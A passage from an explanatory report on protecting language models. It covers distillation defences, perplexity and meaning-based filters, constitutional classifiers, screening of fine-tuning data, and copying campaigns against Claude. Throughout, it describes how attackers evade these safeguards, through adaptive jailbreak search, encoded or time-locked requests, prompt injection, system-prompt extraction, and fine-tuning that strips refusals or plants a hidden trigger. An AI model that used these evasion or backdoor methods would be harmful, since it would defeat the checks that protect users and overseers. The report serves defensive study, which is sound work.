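Hartman and colleagues instead delete selected sentences after the teacher has finished writing. They use the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next, to find sentences that later parts of the trace draw on heavily. They delete expressions of doubt first, then plans and self-checks, and always keep the problem statement and the final answer. The teacher's accuracy can't fall, because it has already given its answer.

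Removing five sentences only slightly lowered a language model's average rating of the writing, from 4.89 to 4.68 on GSM8K and from 4.62 to 4.34 on MATH. Removing ten lowered the GSM8K rating to 3.12, and removing thirty lowered it to 1.06. The rating for the longer MATH traces fell less, to 2.56.

The deletions are also easier to detect than the title *Hiding in Plain Sight* suggests. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text looks to a language model, rose by 24% on MATH after five deletions and by 175% after thirty. Antidistillation sampling raised it by at most 7%, though the deletions kept the meaning closer to the original at the milder settings, so a person might notice less than a statistical filter would.

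A copier who detects that a sentence was deleted still doesn't have the sentence. Hartman and colleagues report that their defence withstood a copier who asked each question four times and kept the longest answer. They don't report an attack in which another model fills in the missing steps. That attack worked against summaries, and it might work here too, since the calculations and the final answer usually remain.

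### Usefulness and copying

All these defences change individual answers, but the provider can rarely tell from a single exchange who is asking or why. Javaheri and colleagues compare a mathematician who asks for a proof with a copier who wants the same proof as training data. Removing steps makes the proof less useful to both, but the copier may lose less, since a student model can learn from thousands of imperfect proofs while the mathematician needs one complete proof. The provider can also lose customers to a rival whose model gives full explanations.

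A provider can accept that loss and refuse some questions in a narrow field where copying would be especially dangerous, such as cybersecurity. Doing the same for mathematics or programming would mean giving up much of its business.

Javaheri and colleagues therefore recommend more work on batch-level defences, which examine many requests together. A request for a proof is ordinary on its own, but looks more like data collection when it is one of 50,000 that systematically cover a mathematics syllabus. As with request limits, the provider has to connect requests from different accounts, and must do so while the requests are still coming in. Javaheri and colleagues believe existing systems probably detect such campaigns only afterwards.

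Hartman and colleagues describe LADS, a defence that works across accounts without having to identify the copier. Normally, a hundred accounts that ask similar questions get a hundred independently drawn answers. LADS makes the random choices behind those answers depend on one another, so the copier gets less variety, while a customer with one account notices no difference. This should most affect copiers who want many different answers to the same question. In one of Javaheri and colleagues' experiments, though, the student did no better with three or eight answers to each question than with one.

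## Rule-based filters on prompts and answers

Degrading answers makes a model harder to copy, but it affects every customer. A filter blocks only the requests and replies that seem to break the provider's rules and leaves most answers unchanged, which makes it the usual fixed defence against prompt-level attacks. Filters work well when a rule can define exactly what to block, but they are less reliable at recognising harmful meaning, because the same meaning can be expressed in many ways.

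### A request's path through a filter

Suppose a bank runs a customer-service chatbot and wants to stop people from abusing it or extracting other customers' card numbers. A simple filter might handle each message in five steps:

1. It normalises the text, for example by converting capitals to lower case and removing invisible characters. Otherwise a rule for "password" would miss "PassWord".
2. It compares the text with lists of forbidden words and patterns. A pattern describes a shape instead of a fixed word, such as 16 digits in a row for a card number.
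3. It computes a score, such as how improbable the text looks, and compares it with a threshold.
4. It blocks the message, passes it to the model, or sends it for a closer check.
5. If the model answers, the filter checks the answer before the customer sees it.

The last step matters because an innocent question can produce a forbidden answer, such as another customer's card number.

Word lists block some harmless text and miss some harmful text. A list that contains "kill" blocks a programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process, but lets through a threat that uses none of the listed words.

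### Perplexity filters

The score in step 3 is often perplexity, which a language model computes from the probability it gives each token:

ln(perplexity) = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens. If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Suppose a prompt has 30 such tokens, followed by 10 tokens of gibberish with a probability of 1/10,000 each. The perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 56, because the ordinary words dilute the gibberish, but the perplexity of the last 10 tokens is 10,000. A filter that checks short windows of text is therefore more likely to detect the gibberish than one that checks the whole prompt at once.

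In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested both versions on open chat models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. The attacks used software to search for strings of tokens that stop a model from refusing a harmful request. These strings looked like gibberish, and at most 1% of the attacks got past either filter.

However, the researchers had set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in a collection of harmful prompts, so every plainly worded harmful request passed. The filter detected one kind of attack rather than harmful intent, and blocking other harmful requests depended on the model's own training. The windowed version also flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions on average, and 16% with the worst of the five models.

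Jain and colleagues then had the attack software search for strings that were probable as well as able to make the models comply, but this was difficult. The best strings made the models comply 52% of the time and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time. The researchers concluded that even a simple filter might be harder to evade with text than with images, but warned that better search software could change this.

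Attackers found ways past perplexity filters within about a year. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) reports an adaptive attack that succeeded against a perplexity filter protecting Llama 2 7B, a model with strong safety training. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), another automated attack raised the average perplexity of only 9 of 21 texts, and ordinary texts varied so much that any threshold would have produced many errors. In Google's tests, described in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a perplexity filter worked extremely well against unreadable strings but poorly against attacks in readable language. Code, web addresses and mathematics also tend to have high perplexity, so the filter risks blocking them. It is still useful for catching unreadable strings because it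 takes little compute.

A provider can also normalise a prompt more drastically by having another model paraphrase it, which tends to destroy a carefully tuned attack string. When Jain and colleagues tried this on one model, the attack's success rate fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for harmful requests with no attack string. But the quality of answers to ordinary instructions fell by 10% to 15%. The researchers also showed that an attacker with the paraphraser's weights could make it reproduce the string intact.

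### Written rules and trained classifiers

A written rule checks the form of a text. Anyone can see why it blocked a message, and it never blocks a message that doesn't match. A trained classifier is a model, usually a language model, that developers trained on many examples labelled harmful or harmless. It scores how harmful a new text seems. It can recognise a threat in words that nobody thought to list, but its developers can't predict exactly what it will block.

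A classifier that nobody retrains is as fixed as a word list. Its weights and threshold stay the same, so an attacker can submit many versions of a prompt and learn which ones pass. Researchers have attacked image classifiers in the same way.

### Why harmful meaning is hard to filter

If each of ten words in a request has three interchangeable options, the request has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, versions. Reordering the sentences or translating them produces more. A word list can cover only a tiny share of these versions, and a classifier has to generalise from the examples its developers included.

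Sometimes the words themselves aren't harmful. An email telling staff to install the attached update is routine if the IT department wrote it and an attack if a stranger did, so a filter that sees only the email can't distinguish the two.

A user can also spread a harmful request over several smaller ones. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call this a mosaic prompt. Their main example is ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Its individual functions can be harmless, and a user could ask for each one in a separate conversation. They compare this to a loophole in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, where several robots each perform an innocent-looking task and together poison someone.

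To use a mosaic, the attacker must know which pieces to ask for and how to assemble them, so it is more useful to an expert who wants to save time than to a beginner who needs the whole plan. A filter that examined a user's whole history could also detect some of these combinations.

### What Glukhov and colleagues proved

Glukhov and colleagues distinguish rules about form from rules about meaning, and give two theoretical reasons why the second sort can't be fully reliable.

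The first applies to programs. A theorem by Henry Rice implies that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a forbidden way. A filter therefore can't reliably recognise all malicious code. As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, not to real ones. It also doesn't rule out a filter that blocks any program it can't verify, although such a filter would block a lot of useful code.

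The second is about encoded answers. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code a user describes, that the user may know how to decode the result, and that an encoded harmful text is as forbidden as the original. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose the filter allows some answers and forbids others.
2. For any allowed answer, some code turns a forbidden text into exactly that answer.
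3. The filter sees only the answer and can't know whether the user has the code, so it has to forbid the allowed answer as well.

The filter must therefore allow everything or nothing. Even a filter that allowed only "yes" and "no" could let a forbidden text through, because each reply can carry one bit. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 replies.

This standard is much stricter than a provider needs, because it forbids an answer if anyone could conceivably decode it. The proof also doesn't cover a filter that reads the prompt, where the instructions for the code would appear. And real models make mistakes when they write in code. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that disguised the request and the answer. The model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of graduate-level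 science fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and 32% with the other, where guessing would score 25%. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat filtering as a computer security problem and combine it with measures such as monitoring users and limiting a model's access to data and tools. A provider could get firm guarantees by allowing only prompts and answers it had approved in advance, but the model would be little more than a lookup table.

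### Hiding a request from a faster filter

A prompt filter has to use less computing power than the model it protects, or the provider would be running two large models. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference in computing power can make the filter ineffective.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic method of locking a message that is quick to set up but takes a long calculation to open. Extra computers don't speed this up, because each step depends on the one before. The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt, much as a watermark hides a signal in text. If opening the puzzle takes ten seconds and the filter has only one, the filter can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one, but the model has enough time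 to open the puzzle and follow the request.

The theorem depends on four assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles are as hard to open as cryptographers believe.
- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- The filter can't see the model's internal workings.
- The model is one that solves such puzzles and obeys what it finds.

The last assumption is the most restrictive. Ball and colleagues prove that such models can exist, though they don't prove that any chatbot in use is one. They admit that the model in their proof is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real. In 2016, for instance, a thief used a flaw that experts had considered theoretical to take more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain.

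Two further theorems cover filters that have as much time as the model, or more. Both require a model that cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by having a public key that the attacker can use to encrypt requests.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on answers, again for a specially constructed model. The filter can have more computing power than the model but has no direct way to determine whether an answer is harmful. They point out that an answer filter would be trivial to build if harm were easy to recognise. The theorem is therefore more relevant to a complicated business plan with hidden consequences than to a leaked password.

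They also consider filters that rewrite prompts, and prove that if a watermark can survive a certain kind of editing, an attacker can hide a request that survives the same editing. Paraphrasing removes most of today's watermarks, so the theorem barely applies to a provider that rewrites every prompt thoroughly.

These proofs rule out a filter that works for every possible model and attacker, but experiments are needed to measure how often a particular filter fails.

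### When attacks are rare

In the earlier example of a chatbot filter, one request in 1,000 was an attack and about nine in ten alerts were false. If attacks are ten times rarer, the filter needs a false alarm rate ten times lower to keep the share of false alerts the same. For example, if 100 of 1,000,000 prompts are malicious, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others produces about 1,095 alerts, of which 95 are correct.

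| Malicious prompts caught | Innocent prompts flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 95% | 9% | 95 | 90,000 | 0.1% |

Catching every attack would hardly change the share of alerts that are real attacks, but cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to about half. The last row uses the average false alarm rate of Jain and colleagues' windowed perplexity filter.

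Whether these errors are acceptable depends on what the provider does with an alert. Refusing one innocent prompt in 1,000 is a minor nuisance, but closing an account after every alert would shut out about ten innocent customers for each attacker. A provider can also use a filter that needs little computing to select prompts for a more accurate one that needs more. Most false alarms then only use some extra computing time.

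### Trained filters against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025) tested twelve defences, including four filters trained to detect prompt injection. In the automated tests, the attacker could see each filter's verdict and confidence score and keep improving its attempts. The attacker succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

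Access to the confidence score helps an attacker considerably, and a provider can withhold it. But in a competition with more than 500 participants, people with less feedback still produced 123 successful injections against the filters, even under the strictest setting. On a selection of scenarios and defences from the whole study, the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time, with a success by any one of them counting for the group.

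Many of the successful injections, like the email about installing an update, contained nothing obviously harmful. A stricter filter would have caught more of them, but it would also have blocked more ordinary messages. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks either. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful as one layer of defence, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

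At least three of the four filters were small classifiers based on BERT, a family of language models from 2018, so the results don't show how a much larger classifier would perform, especially one that also checks the answers.

### Checking answers for a known secret

One kind of filter did much better in an April 2026 study by Deep, Emmons and colleagues, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. The researchers placed three secrets, including a database access ID, in a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation. An automated attacker tried to extract the secrets, making ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds and learning from each response. The attacker and the chatbot both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters switched off.

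| Defence | Round of first severe leak |
|---|---|
| Pattern list and classifier on prompts | 39 |
| Instructions never to reveal secrets | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Instructions ranking the system prompt above the user | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the prompt | 277 |
| Exact-match check on answers | None in 500 rounds |

The answer check was ordinary code that blocked any response containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues ran it three times alone and three times with all the other defences. They report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs they describe, at 5,000 attacks each, would total 30,000.

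This perfect score was almost guaranteed, because the program that counted leaks looked for exact matches, just as the filter did. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both would miss a secret that the model reworded, encoded or spelled out one character at a time. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can't use persuasion to override a rule written in code, but it doesn't show that no secrets leaked.

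An exact secret is also unusually easy to protect, because the developer knows every character of it and it has no legitimate reason to appear in an answer. By contrast, no one can list every sentence that could help someone build a weapon or defraud a pensioner. If the developer can keep the secret out of the prompt, as Deep and colleagues also recommend, the model cannot reveal it.

Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells testing of this kind, and the paper recommends its products by name. The paper also puts less emphasis on a result that favours the defences it criticises. When the researchers combined all of these defences but left out the answer check, the combination lasted 500 rounds, although each defence alone had failed within 300. Only 23 of 5,000 attacks on the combination leaked anything, and the worst leak scored too low to include any of the three secrets word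 for word.

### Constitutional classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, provides the strongest evidence for filters based on meaning. It describes a pair of classifiers that check prompts and answers for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of what is allowed and forbidden. It might permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid explaining how to purify a restricted chemical.

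The developers turn these rules into a filter in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes thousands of questions and answers in the allowed and forbidden categories.
2. Software translates and rewords these examples and adds known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifiers see many forms of the same content.
3. The developers add harmless conversations to reduce false alarms.
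4. They train one classifier on prompts and another on answers. The second updates its score with every new token and can stop an answer partway through.

Sharma and colleagues were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. A beginner making a weapon would need reliable help with many steps. An attacker with an independent 60% chance of getting a full answer for each of ten steps would have only a 0.6% chance of getting all ten.

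A test of a prototype offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it. In none of their 113 reports did the model answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model, although in nine it answered more than six. One jailbreak seemed to succeed completely, but this was because a software error let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

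The prototype was also unusable, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version used a longer list of allowed topics and different thresholds. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or about 19 in the sample of 5,000, and added 24% to the cost of running the model. The bounty hunters had attacked the prototype, though, so the hours they spent aren't evidence that the later version resists attack.

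### Later versions

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested the two-classifier design further and found serious weaknesses. Some attacks scattered a harmful request through a long, innocent-looking prompt. Others made the model answer in terms that seemed harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the question. Four jailbreaks got the model to answer every test question with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

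The researchers replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with its prompt. To reduce computation, they added a smaller classifier that checks every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. In the final version, a linear probe does this first check by computing a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activations as it writes, which adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the scores from both.

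The table counts an attack as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
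| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reductions in cost are clear, but the ranking by security is less certain. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious attacks on average, so one or none would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Together, the three newer systems had 8 serious attacks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, which is harder to attribute to chance. The systems also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards partway through.

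The final version would refuse about 0.05% of ordinary requests, far below the 9% that Jain and colleagues' windowed filter flagged, even though the newer system judges meaning. Its task is easier than that of the filters Nasr and colleagues defeated, because detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are harmful whoever asks for them, while an instruction to delete a file may be what the user wants. It also reads the model's internal state, so the theorem about filters without that access does not apply to it.

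Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. Attackers in the same kind of bounty programme had also found none against the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme did find one, using automated tools and substantial effort. The result for the final version is therefore good evidence that a universal jailbreak is hard to find, but much weaker evidence that none exists.

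## Screening the data sent to a fine-tuning service

Filters on prompts and answers leave the model unchanged, but a provider that also sells fine-tuning lets customers change it. A few training examples may be enough to make the model stop refusing harmful requests. The provider can inspect the training data first, but examples that are each acceptable can still do harm when the model learns from them together.

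### Where a provider can intervene

Suppose an insurer wants a chatbot that writes claims letters in its house style. The process in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* gives the provider a chance to intervene at each of three stages:

1. The insurer uploads a file of example prompts, each with the answer it wants. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples and suggests starting with 50. The provider can screen the file and reject it.
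2. The provider trains a copy of its model on the file, using its own computers. It can test the tuned model before releasing it.
3. The insurer uses the tuned model through the API and never receives the weights. The provider can monitor the requests and answers.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for GPT-4o and similar models, describes checks at the first two stages. Microsoft screens the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds content above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the tuned model and blocks the model if too many answers are harmful. Customers can't change the thresholds.

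A customer whose data is rejected learns which categories failed and isn't charged for the job. This is fair to honest customers, but it also gives attackers feedback at no charge. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which attackers can improve prompt injections by using the error figures that some services report during training.

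For the third stage, OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company monitors requests to GPT-5. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If it continues, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to the model.

These checks sometimes stop honest customers. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that a model had failed the safety test after training on data that had passed before. Someone replied that OpenAI had released a fix. In another post, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer reported a rejection after checking every example with OpenAI's public moderation tool and finding nothing wrong. Two complaints aren't enough to tell how common such errors are.

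### Safety loss from ordinary training data

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that fine-tuning can undo safety training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat on their own computers. They gave each model 330 forbidden requests and counted how many answers GPT-4 rated 5 out of 5 for harmfulness. Alpaca and Dolly, in the table, are public collections of ordinary instructions and answers.

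| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2 7B Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because the researchers used different system prompts.

Fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly weakened the safety of both models, even though these datasets are meant only to make a model more helpful. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have partly forgotten their safety training, or that training a model to be helpful may work against its tendency to refuse. In other tests on Alpaca, larger weight updates and smaller batches generally reduced safety more. A firm could therefore unknowingly make its own chatbot less safe by choosing poor settings.

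Ordinary fine-tuning damaged safety unevenly, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker categories. Microsoft's test covers four other categories, so it could miss some of the most likely damage. The fine-tuned models were from 2023, and newer ones may lose more or less of their safety training.

A better filter would have caught the openly harmful examples. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 21 of the 100 harmful answers, but GPT-4 gave all 100 examples its highest harmfulness score. However, the researchers also wrote ten examples that contained nothing explicitly harmful but were designed to weaken refusals. Neither GPT-4 nor any of the moderation tools flagged them, and training on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%.

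### The limit on judging examples one at a time

Training adjusts a model's weights to fit the whole dataset, so a pattern across many examples can change the model's behaviour even if every example is acceptable. Suppose a company trains a recruitment assistant on 20 past decisions, each between a man and a woman with equal qualifications, and the man was chosen every time. Each choice is defensible on its own, but all 20 would favour the man by chance only about once in a million times, and the assistant would probably learn to prefer men. A filter that checks each decision separately cannot detect this pattern.

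Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, apply the same reasoning to deliberate attacks. They call a filter "pointwise" if it judges each training example, or each later conversation with the tuned model, on its own. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A useful service has to accept the kinds of examples that honest customers upload. Some of these contain harmful text for a good reason, such as a request to translate a threatening message.
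2. Most requests have several equally natural answers, so an honest dataset contains a lot of harmless variation.
3. An attacker can assemble a dataset entirely from such examples, so that only the pattern across them teaches the model something forbidden.
4. A pointwise filter that blocked these examples would also have to block the same examples from honest customers.

A more intelligent filter doesn't escape this argument, because the evidence isn't in any single example.

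Davies and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's fine-tuning service with GPT-4o. Their data passed OpenAI's screening. The tuned models then correctly answered 98% of 61 multiple-choice questions about making explosives and all 39 questions about violating copyright, where guessing would score about 25%. They also built a stricter pointwise monitor for conversations with the tuned model. It blocked 66% to 77% of exchanges from two older attacks, but the new attacks still got correct answers past it for 82% to 100% of the questions.

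Banning all harmful text from the training data would not have solved the problem. When the researchers trained models only on examples without such text, the models still correctly answered between 69% and 97% of the questions with the monitor running.

These results are better evidence about filters than about the danger to the public. A multiple-choice answer reveals far less than written instructions, and the attackers trained on similar questions whose answers they already knew. Davies and colleagues believe other attacks are more practical. They outline an extension to free-form answers, but their main experiments didn't test it.

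Pointwise filters can also simply miss harmful content. An, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* that specially constructed training data substantially reduced detection by several guard models, which are classifiers built to recognise harmful text. They recommend adding defences that work during training.

### Testing the tuned model and auditing the whole job

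A provider can test the fine-tuned model instead of inspecting the data. This should reveal when an honest customer's data has weakened the model's refusals, provided the test covers the right subjects. But an attacker can train the model to misbehave only when a request contains a secret trigger. Qi and colleagues built such a model from GPT-3.5 Turbo. It gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of forbidden requests without the trigger and 63.3% with it.

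The training data may show what to test for. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 audit each fine-tuning job. It could read the dataset, question the model before and after training, run safety tests and adapt those tests to anything suspicious in the data. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

The researchers used eight harmful models and five honest ones, all trained through OpenAI's service, and audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. They chose attacks whose training examples all passed content moderation. The table gives the share of audits that caught a harmful model at a false positive rate of 1%.

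| What the auditor could use | Harmful jobs caught |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| A standard safety test | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| Data, questions and the standard test | 35.6% |
| Data, questions and a test adapted to the data | 47.7% |
| All of these except the standard test, plus a summary of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

The auditor did much better when it could connect the data with the model's behaviour, but it still missed nearly half of the harmful jobs. The exact figures also depend heavily on how many false alarms are allowed. With only 100 audits of honest models for each set of tools, a 1% false positive rate is a single false alarm. When the researchers allowed none, the full set of tools caught only 6.2% of harmful jobs, while the combination of data, questions and adapted test caught 45.3%.

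As with prompt filters, most alerts are false when attacks are rare. At the detection and false-alarm rates in the last row, about two in three alerts would be false if one job in 100 were malicious. Some false alarms may still be useful, because Egler and colleagues found that the auditor sometimes detected real but unintended weaknesses in the benign models.

An attacker who knows about the auditor can also adapt to it, for example by adding documents to the dataset meant only to distract it. Davies and colleagues show that an attacker can also make a pattern harder to find by varying it more, with little loss of accuracy. Counting men and women was easy in the recruitment example because the relevant feature was obvious. A provider looking for an unknown pattern would have to test many possible features, and each test would add a chance of a false alarm.

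### Mixing in safety data

The provider controls the training, so it can add its own examples of harmful requests with refusals to every customer's file. Qi and colleagues measured the effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Customer's data | No safety examples | With safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 openly harmful examples | 91.8% | 23.0% (100 added) |
| Ten examples designed to weaken refusals | 87.3% | 13.0% (10 added) |
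| Alpaca | 31.8% | 19.7% (500 added) |

Adding safety examples helped in every case but never restored the original level of safety. With Alpaca, 1,000 safety examples gave a slightly worse result (22.1%) than 500.

Safety data also does little against a secret trigger. The dataset in Qi and colleagues' trigger experiment contained 100 refusals alongside 100 harmful examples. The model learned to refuse forbidden requests that lacked the trigger, which made it look safer than it was, but it still complied when the trigger was present.

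### Restricting who may train

A provider can also limit fine-tuning to customers it knows. This makes it harder for an attacker to open a new account after each rejection, but it doesn't stop an established customer or someone who has taken over that customer's account.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and from 2 July those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days could no longer start new jobs. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027, and existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. The closure isn't evidence that the filters failed, because OpenAI gives no safety reason for it.

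Other services remain open. Microsoft expanded reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies a way of grading the model's answers, in April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). A provider that offers this has to check both the training data and what the grader rewards. The attacks described here used example answers instead of graders, and the tests on OpenAI's service date from 2023 to 2025, so they provide little evidence of how well today's services would detect a malicious grader.

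### Public weights and tamper-resistant training

A data filter works only because customers have to send their data to the provider. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it on their own computer, where the developer can't screen the data, test the result or monitor its use. Qi and colleagues raised Llama 2 7B Chat's harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 50% with only ten harmful examples and five weight updates. A licence can require safety checks after fine-tuning, but the developer has to find violators and prove that they used its model, for instance with a fingerprint.

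Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model's refusals harder to remove, and it is the only defence in this group that is downloaded with the weights, but most of the recent research concerns fine-tuning services. *Surgery* (2026) assumes that the provider can't separate harmful examples from benign ones, and *Antibody* (2026) gives the provider full control over the fine-tuning process, which a developer loses once the weights are public. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) sets a task closer to the public case, in which the provider has to strengthen the model before seeing any customer's data and without knowing how much of it will be harmful. Durability is the main difficulty, because an attacker with the weights can keep training. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that existing defences collapse under persistent fine-tuning and proposes a new one. Researchers proposing a new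 defence have an interest in showing that earlier ones fail, but the finding is plausible, since slowing the loss of refusals doesn't necessarily prevent it. For now, tamper-resistant training is better regarded as a way to make misuse harder, rather than as a reason to consider public weights safe.

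## How quickly attackers and defenders adapt to each other

A defence can often only slow an attacker down, so its value depends largely on how long the delay lasts and whether the defender uses that time to build something better. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published dates and counts from copying campaigns against their services, which give a rough idea of how fast each side adapts.

### What repetition does to a good filter

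Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts. The chance that at least one of n independent attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is 1% for a single attempt, 18% for 20 attempts and 63% for 100.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the danger. It overstates the danger when an attacker's attempts resemble one another. In an extreme case, one idea in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. The filter still stops 99% of attempts on average, but an attacker who picks one idea at random and sends 100 slight variations of it has only a 1% chance of success.

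The formula underestimates the chance of success when the attacker learns from each refusal. If the success rate starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with every attempt, the chance of at least one success is 33% after 20 attempts and 99.8% after 100. Attackers can also share what they find, so that the next person succeeds on the first try. A test that replays a fixed collection of known attacks can't measure this learning. Nasr and colleagues' automated attackers did learn, which helps explain why they beat most of the filters they faced.

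The attacker's goal matters as much as the success rate. The same filter protects a model much better against copying than against a jailbreak, because someone who wants one dangerous answer can stop after one success, while someone who wants to train a student model needs many thousands of outputs. At a success rate of 1%, each output takes 100 requests on average.

### Three campaigns against Claude

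The 24,000 fraudulent accounts mentioned earlier belonged to three campaigns. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes the campaigns to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek (over 150,000 exchanges), Moonshot AI (over 3.4 million) and MiniMax (over 13 million). Google has reported a single, smaller campaign of over 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

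Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which resell access through many accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. The three campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could easily reach that number, so a limit low enough to stop the copying would also have blocked many ordinary customers.

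Anthropic could recognise the campaigns only by looking across accounts. A single request for careful data analysis is ordinary, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests in synchronised bursts.

The campaigns also adjusted to what Anthropic did. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax was switching to a better teacher model, which may have required little more than changing the model's name in each request, so the 24 hours is not a measure of how long it took to defeat a new defence.

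Only Anthropic has seen most of the evidence behind the attributions, such as IP addresses and request metadata, although other companies observed the same activity in some cases. Anthropic also uses the findings to argue for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

### The July campaign against OpenAI

Some of the copiers were already trying to obtain Claude's reasoning as well as its answers. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, and Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct reasoning traces. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a more direct approach that OpenAI observed in July 2026.

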